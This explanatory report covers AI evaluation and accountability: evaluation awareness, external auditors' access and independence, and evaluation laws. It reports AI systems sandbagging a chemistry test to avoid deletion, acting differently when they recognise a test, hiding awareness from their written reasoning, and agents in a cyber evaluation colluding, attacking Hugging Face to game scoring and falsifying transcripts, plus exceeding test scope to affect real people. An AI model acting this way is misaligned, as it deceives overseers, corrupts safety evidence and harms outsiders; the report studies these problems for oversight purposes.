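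An expiry date should apply to the test, not to the duty. If the duty lapsed with the benchmark, developers would gain from any delay in replacing it. Keeping the old threshold in force until a new test is ready gives them a reason to help build it. They do not need to know the test's contents in advance. A learner driver knows which skills the examiner will assess but not the route, and knowing the route would make the result less informative.

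## Can a test be trusted when the model may recognise it?

Even on a secret route, a driving test is informative only if the learner drives the same way with no examiner in the car. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and this may change how the model behaves. It may fail a test of dangerous abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual on a test of its propensities. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may also behave worse, because it expects nothing in a simulation to have real consequences.

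A model that recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour threatens accountability more directly than saturation or contamination does. A forum can discover those two faults by examining the test. But even a sound test may give a misleading result if the model does this, because it has shaped the information the forum receives.

### Volkswagen's cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls ran fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the gap when they measured emissions on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made the deception public in September 2015.

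Volkswagen employees wrote that software, so investigators could look for the code and ask who had approved it. But a model may learn to treat tests differently without anyone instructing it to. Li and colleagues cite work that found that OpenAI's o3, after training aimed only at improving its capabilities, reasoned about how it was being assessed. In such a case there is no code to find, and the developer can honestly say it didn't know. The developer is still accountable for how it trained and tested the model, but the charge is closer to negligence than to fraud.

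### How often models recognise a test

Li and colleagues collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read them and answered up to five questions about whether each record came from a test. Each record's score was the share of answers that were "test". For each model, the researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

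Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, but the researchers didn't check this.

Models also rarely mention that they have recognised a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. However, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

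Anthropic has also looked for signs of awareness in its models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness* (not O'Brien's report), an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The model showed unspoken awareness in 6.5% of conversation turns and spoken awareness in 1.1%.

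For newer models, Anthropic used a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the internal signs connect test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous cheema (2026), reports that measure as 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% and 43% figures come from different measures, so they don't form a trend, but the four later figures do suggest a rise.

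### What changes when they do

None of these percentages measures how much behaviour changes or in which direction. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's latest system card contains little or no estimate of either.

The clearest example of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, comes from a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. According to O'Brien, the researchers gave o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note saying that they would delete high-scoring models. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Most tests don't give a model such a motive, so the experiment shows that sandbagging is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

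peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the size of an effect. The test environment offered Claude Fable 5.2 a tempting way to cheat, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and being told about a test may not have the same effect as noticing one. But the model also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good record on the more obvious traps may not carry over to normal work.

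A change of this size could badly distort a test. If a model recognises a share r of tests, and misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate u when it doesn't, then

observed rate = r · a + (1 − r) · u

Suppose a model recognises the test in 80% of runs (r), and misbehaves in 7% of those runs (a) and 34% of the others (u). The test would show misbehaviour in about 12% of runs, but users would see it in 34% if the model never suspected they were testing it.

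Developers could measure such effects by running the same test with and without a cue. About 35 runs under each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall from 34% to 7%, but detecting a fall from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400 runs under each. A small experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves consistently.

### When the agents went after the scoring

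In July 2026, models that knew they were in a test tried to manipulate the result. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the incident with METR.

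The investigators' report (METR, 2026) found that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They joined the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it, and they realised that what they were doing was out of scope and unethical. They expected an automatic check on how they had got their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one.

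These agents wanted higher scores, the reverse of sandbagging, so evaluators can't take successes at face value either. They also can't fully trust their records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries about what an agent had done. The ones METR noticed were obvious trials, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases. METR had searched the transcripts with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed some of the tampering. Greenblatt reports that the same model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. METR attributes the misses mostly to the complexity of the tampering, but anyone who uses AI to check records of AI behaviour has to consider whether the checker can be trusted.

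Tests can also harm uninvolved people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, its standard practice at the time, but has since stopped doing so.

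*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists making tests resemble real use among the main remedies for evaluation awareness. The most realistic environment for a hacking test is the real internet, where mistakes can harm outsiders. Testing in a sealed copy is safer but may be less realistic, and it gives the model more clues that it is in a test.

### Reading the model's reasoning

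Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search it for signs of test awareness or plans to cheat. This worked in July, when the agents wrote openly about faking records. METR saw little interest from the agents in disguising their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries not to train on it.

But the 2.3% disclosure rate for Opus 4.6 shows how much a reader could miss. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a Mythos model whose behaviour reflected test awareness that never appeared in its written reasoning, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.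 Incriminating reasoning from such a model is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than clean reasoning is of its absence.

### Asking the developer

Outsiders can't tell from a transcript whether training taught a model to conceal information in its reasoning. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it therefore gave OpenAI a checklist of assurances, including one that the company hadn't trained the model to do this. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied partly on an interview with an Anthropic staff member and on a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the factors affecting control over it.

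Assurances suit accountability because somebody can be held to a statement about a model even when the facts are uncertain. A false statement would give a regulator grounds for action. But a developer can only vouch for what it did and what it knows. Even if it honestly states that nobody trained a model to sandbag, the model may still have learned to.

### Comparing tests with use

Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and developers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in actual use. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around restrictions or started other agents with permission checks switched off. It found no sandbagging.

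The comparison works less well for models than for cars. A diesel car pollutes on every trip, so a few drives are enough to reveal a difference. A model may get very few chances to help build a weapon, so months of ordinary use may reveal nothing. Sandbagging is also hard to recognise there, because whoever monitors the model needs to know that it could have given a better answer.

Another method takes real conversations, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. The test looks like real use because most of its text comes from real use. However, Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the original conversation affected how test-like the record seemed, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the new model's own family, but a developer may not have enough suitable ones before release.

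### Does disclosure stop working?

Rost argues that evaluation awareness undermines forced disclosure, the usual remedy for secrecy. On this argument, disclosure would work for sentencing algorithms, which don't react to being examined, but it fails once a system can detect an evaluation and respond to it. Rost calls this problem adversarial opacity. Even with a model's weights and training logs, an evaluator may be unable to tell what the model will do in use. Rost also describes "self-referential opacity", in which a company designs, runs and interprets its own tests, leaving no outside overseer for disclosure to help.

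To support the claim about models, Rost says that they detect safety evaluations with accuracy approaching 80% "and adjust their outputs accordingly". The 80% comes from O'Brien's report, where it is the rate at which Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations, and it does not measure how often the model then behaved differently. The o3 experiment shows that such adjustment can happen, and peralice's shows that it can be large, but neither shows that it is common enough to make evaluations useless.

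Some evidence also suggests that disclosing more than a model's answers helps evaluators. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated with misuse more often, although the effect on deception was limited. An evaluator with access only to the model's answers could not have run that experiment. Similarly, METR could work out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face because it had access to their reasoning.

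Volkswagen is a difficult case for Rost's boundary too. The cars were simple machines that detected a test and responded to it, yet disclosing their software would have exposed the trick. Overseers' ability to understand how a system adapts seems to be what matters. Rost comes closer to this view in a companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which argues that theories of governance assume a rough parity between the minds of the governors and the governed. Current methods for examining a model's internal activity give a partial understanding at best, so the argument may become stronger if models improve faster than those methods do.

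Rost offers the argument as a hypothesis based on six arrangements. The arrangements for the most capable models also tend to have the weakest legal powers, so Rost's ratings can't show whether the problem comes from the models or the institutions. The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion, that publishing a model's test results isn't enough when the model may have recognised the test.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can't produce a success, so it is no reason for the regulator of Larkfield, the invented developer, to discount the seven break-ins. If all 20 runs had failed, the regulator would want to know whether the model also failed with its test awareness suppressed. It could find out only if Larkfield ran that experiment or gave someone else access to the model's internals.

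## What independence and access do outside evaluators need?

A regulator that has only the developer's system card must trust the company it is supposed to judge. An outside evaluator, meaning a body other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence, can help only if it sees enough to find a problem and is free to report it. At present, the developer largely decides what the evaluator can see and report. Opening a model's internals to outsiders is a large concession, because the weights and training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

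### What an outsider has to see and do

An evaluator needs the released model to test what the public can get out of it, and a version without safeguards to test what could happen if those safeguards failed. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness (METR, 2026).

Testing that starts only once a model is finished can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it.

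Time and computing power also affect the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens would have reported a much lower score.

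Records of what a model did can substantially change a finding. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. In a test for sandbagging, Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, and it still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have been too confident that the model does not sandbag.

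Internal documents and interviews cover what no test can reveal, such as whether the developer left out unfavourable runs or followed its own rule for approving a release.

Finally, the evaluator has to be able to publish. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it because METR had received sensitive information. Such a review may change nothing, but blocking reports can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. If 30 of 100 audits find a serious problem and companies block half of those 30, only 15 of the 85 published reports, or 18%, describe a serious problem. A public register that listed each audit when it began would at least show that 15 reports were missing.

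### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level requires more access than the one below and rules out more ways the audit's conclusions could be wrong.

| Level | What the auditor gets | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
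| AAL-1 | A few weeks with several versions of a model, its reasoning and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months of deeper access, with decision records, samples of logs and staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
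| AAL-3 | Years of monitoring, full access to every model and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to an agreed limit on computing, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating, or compromised chips |

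Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

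At AAL-1, an auditor could repeat the network test that Larkfield, the invented developer, ran on its model, to check whether the success rate was near 7 in 20. At AAL-2, the auditor could search the logs for runs that Larkfield hadn't reported. But Larkfield might also have a stronger model that only its own staff use, and an auditor could count on finding it only at AAL-3. Readers who treat a correct finding about the tested model as a verdict on the company make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

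The levels matter most when the findings are reassuring. A successful break-in is good evidence of danger even if the audit lasted only three weeks, but an auditor who reports that the company has no dangerous model must rule out everything the audit might have missed.

### METR's study of four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is an early example of outside evaluators getting unusually wide access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

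Tests of a single released model could not have shown whether a company's AI agents could operate unnoticed, because that depends on the permissions the company gives them and how closely it watches them. METR (2025) therefore planned to assess each company as a whole and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* notes that no existing regulation was designed to measure this danger, so a company with more to hide could have declined to take part.

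The companies had to approve any non-public evidence that appeared in the report. METR could reach an alarming conclusion, but readers could not check all the evidence behind it. The same problem arose in November, when Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the pace of Anthropic's research.

The report resembles an audit at AAL-2 or higher in scope, because it covered company practices and unreleased models. But METR also used a questionnaire, and AAL-2 auditors are supposed to rely on direct evidence rather than on what the company tells them. The report is best read as strong evidence that the danger was plausible, and it would be weaker evidence that any of the four companies had it under control.

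### Working inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In November the company named four organisations for its pilot: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which studies models' internals). Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The published terms meet some of the letter's conditions but fall short of others.

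| What the letter asks for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| The access of a highly privileged employee | Transluce gets selected models, tests and records, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive conversations with staff who aren't on an approved list |
| Publication of findings, with temporary redactions for a few stated reasons | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
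| Unfiltered communication with the board | Transluce's full findings go to a board safety committee, which it can also approach directly |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the voluntary pilots but thinks they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

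The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because METR's report suggests that some of the greatest dangers arise before release. The board committee will see those results, but that committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

The evaluators won a useful right to describe the limits placed on them. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

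*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, provided the delay has a fixed end. The open letter likewise allows redactions to protect security if they are temporary.

### From access to evidence

An evaluator can work inside a company and still learn nothing a regulator can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make promised access produce useful results. If Larkfield lets an evaluator read 500 documents that Larkfield chose, the evaluator has access but does not yet have evidence. To produce evidence, the evaluator must state a claim, run a check that could prove it false, and record enough for someone else to judge the result.

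In its May 2026 recommendations for outside evaluations, OpenAI says a report should state whether the evaluation estimates what a model can do, tests safeguards or compares models, because each purpose needs a different harness. A fair comparison holds the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, while an estimate of ability needs the strongest harness that a capable user could reasonably build. The report should also describe the tested system, the budget and the elicitation, and explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, leaked questions, faulty tasks and sandbagging.

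Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, ask for more about the people and the contract. Their proposed card has six items:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the result will go out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, computing and money they had
- how the company or others selected them, and who paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections

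Throughout, auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

On a scale of 0 to 2, Staufer and colleagues scored how fully 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 disclosed each item. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen reports disclosed nothing about selection and payment, including all seven by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute. Outside evaluators were therefore no better than developers at disclosing the facts that readers need to judge their independence. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, and practice has improved since, for example with METR's note about OpenAI's approval of its post.

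OpenAI and its critics agree on the technical content of a good report. OpenAI, Staufer and colleagues, and the open letter all call for evaluators to explain their methods, and OpenAI accepts that a score is only a lower bound if performance is still rising with the budget. But the May recommendations do not call for disclosure of who selected the evaluator, who paid, or who could change the text. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is closer to the critics' position, with protocols for cooling-off periods and for disclosing conflicts of interest.

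### Who pays the evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 others, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received funding from developers whose models they had helped to evaluate. Much of the money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and funding was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

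This method can show who depends on whom, but not whether the dependence changed any result. Funding could be concentrated because a few donors want to influence the findings, or because few donors care about the subject. To look for bias, researchers would have to compare results from evaluators with different funders who tested the same model with similar access. The map also includes only disclosed relationships and evaluations that developers chose to cite, so it would miss an unfavourable test that a developer didn't cite.

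Evaluators can refuse money from AI companies and still depend on them for access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have provided access and free use of their models. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists, 12 involved the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and may need it again the next year.

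Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, can't deal with the pressure evaluators face over future access. He also objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues, who cite AEF-1 favourably, share the concern about future access and note that even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may fear losing later work.

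Financial auditing commonly limits the share of a firm's fees that can come from any one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such limits are hard to meet when there are so few AI developers to audit. A firm that audited four developers for equal fees and did nothing else would get 25% of its income from each. To bring that down to 15%, it would need to get 40% of its income from other work. A regulator could instead charge developers a levy and assign the auditors itself. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work, though auditors would depend on the regulator.

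Evaluators funded by donors can avoid charging fees, but the funding may not last. A poorly funded evaluator may have to accept whatever access and computing power the developer offers, and it will struggle to pay for security.

### Secrets and leaks

Developers have good reasons to worry about security. An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target because it may hold secrets from each. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Publishing the details of a successful attack could also help criminals repeat it.

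Most of these dangers are reasons to control how evaluators work, not to exclude them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having evaluators work on site and use monitored devices, and giving only part of the team the most sensitive material. Software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried one version, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

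Working on-site can reduce evaluators' independence. OpenAI will supply Transluce's devices and infrastructure, which protects OpenAI's secrets but could also let the company see what the evaluators are testing. Brundage and colleagues say that a secure environment should prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. A third party could run the environment, but it would also need strong security.

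The need for secrecy also varies with the reader. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. The summary may have to omit details of an attack or a training method. It is much harder to justify hiding who did the audit, how long it took, who paid and what the company refused to show.

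### Buyers who can't test

Most organisations that use AI will never hire an auditor, but they can test a system on their own work unless the contract forbids it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI platform. The terms prohibited the school from any "test or review" of the system, even though the school's staff included experts in AI governance. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that it may have been standard wording, in which case less careful buyers may have signed it.

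One contract can't show how common such clauses are. The US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to monitor and evaluate the AI they use, and to make sure their contracts don't prevent them from testing tools for public-facing or high-stakes work. Private buyers generally have to negotiate for the right to test.

A buyer needs much less access than an auditor. The law school needed only permission to try its own legal questions on the model, keep the answers and compare results with other schools. It did not need the model's weights or training records. Security is therefore a weak reason to ban testing, although a vendor could reasonably forbid tests that disrupt its service or expose other customers' data.

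A buyer who is allowed to test an AI tool may still learn little about it. Ho and colleagues cite a leading US law firm whose lawyers spent more than a year trying out an AI legal assistant, reportedly without rigorously measuring whether it made them more productive.

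## How do laws and courts use evaluations?

Laws in the European Union and three US states impose duties related to evaluation on the largest AI developers. Depending on the law, a developer must test its models, publish its safety plans, submit to an audit, report incidents or take a model off the market. Courts usually become involved after something has gone wrong, when an old test result can show what the developer knew.

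| Law | When it applies | Who must comply | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Developers of models that pose systemic risk | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The developer |
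| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | The developer, and an independent auditor every year |

All four laws use training compute to pick out the models they cover.

### A duty to test

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four laws that directly orders developers to test their models. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act doesn't name the tests or set a pass mark. The *Code of Practice* gives more detailed instructions. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the Code also calls for independent assessment in some situations.

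Signing the Code is voluntary. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a developer may rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. However, only an official European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that didn't sign it, so the EU's most detailed testing rules bind only the companies that accepted them.

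The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. According to The Next Web, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has hired outside help, including METR, which is contracted to support the Commission's methods for assessing loss of control. The Commission doesn't need a developer's permission to evaluate a model under these powers, whereas METR's own arrangements with developers are voluntary.

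### A duty to publish

California's SB 53 lets developers choose which tests to run. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess dangerous capabilities and will respond to them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models that only their staff use.

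The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company publishes it. The company can still change the promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A vague framework also carries less legal risk for the company because it is hard to violate.

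The law's supporters and critics disagree about whether this is enough. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill by dropping safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's law follows a similar model and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

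*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called the general approach "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the bargain behind SB 53. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. They could lock in bad policies by acting too early or leave people unprotected by waiting.

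A year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues still treat some basic questions as open, including which companies such laws should cover and how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail largely determines whether anyone can check that a developer has followed its framework. If Larkfield, the invented developer, promises to "assess cyber risks using appropriate methods", almost any test would satisfy the promise. But if it promises at least 20 attempts on a named network with the safeguards off, and extra protection if the model succeeds in 20% of them, an inspector can compare the promise with the records.

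Singer and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. This suggests that the state has made more progress on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. The people who could do the verifying are also in demand elsewhere. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a third, who was in the report's advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

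### A duty to submit to audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California has so far focused on creating a supply of auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws from September. SB 813 provides for independent organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says that the organisations will review models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. A recommendation is weaker than an order, but a developer that received one would find it harder to claim later that it had not been warned.

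New York has no comparable requirement for third-party assessment. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the state should add one and not let developers pick their own assessors, even with rules against conflicts of interest.

The standard an auditor applies matters as much as the choice of auditor. If an auditor checks Larkfield only against its own framework, a clean report means only that Larkfield kept its promises, however modest. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that companies, not regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others judge their AI systems. Requiring an audit doesn't solve that problem unless someone other than the company writes the standard.

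### A duty to report incidents

Unlike a test, which estimates what a model might do, an incident report records what it did, and the deadlines for filing one vary. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger, and New York will give them 72 hours. The AI Act sets no fixed period and requires reports "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves no definite point at which a company breaches the duty, although the *Code of Practice* gives its signatories a schedule.

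A law's definitions can matter more than its deadlines because they determine which incidents it covers. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that its narrowness was a mistake.

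Under SB 53, then, the attack resembled a near miss. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act, which found that neither law requires developers to report near misses or to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. These gaps are serious because when agents escape a test without hurting anyone, the escape provides a warning and does little harm. Aviation regulators collect near-miss reports for this reason.

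### An order to stop

The duty to stop is the most drastic of these duties and the rarest. The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, and signatories to the Code promise not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable. SB 53 gives California's officials no such power.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a November 2026 state report, which recommends that the state itself set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and release. Under the recommendations, the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

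A shutdown order can be based on an event, such as agents attacking another company, but a cap on the speed-up from automated research requires a measurement. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace varied widely with the method of analysis, so a state that wanted such a cap would have to choose a method in advance and defend it in court. A limit on the computing power a company devotes to automated research would be easier to check but less closely tied to the danger.

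### What twenty other jurisdictions regulate

Most governments have no leading developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions in this position, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and the UK, and left out the United States and China. They found 127 prohibitions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and sorted them by what each one targets.

| Target | Meaning | Prohibitions | What enforcement needs |
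|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do, however people use it | 24 | Tests before release |
| Use | A particular application or setting | 90 | Checks on how people behave |
| Outcome | A harmful result, whatever anyone intended | 13 | Incident reports and liability |

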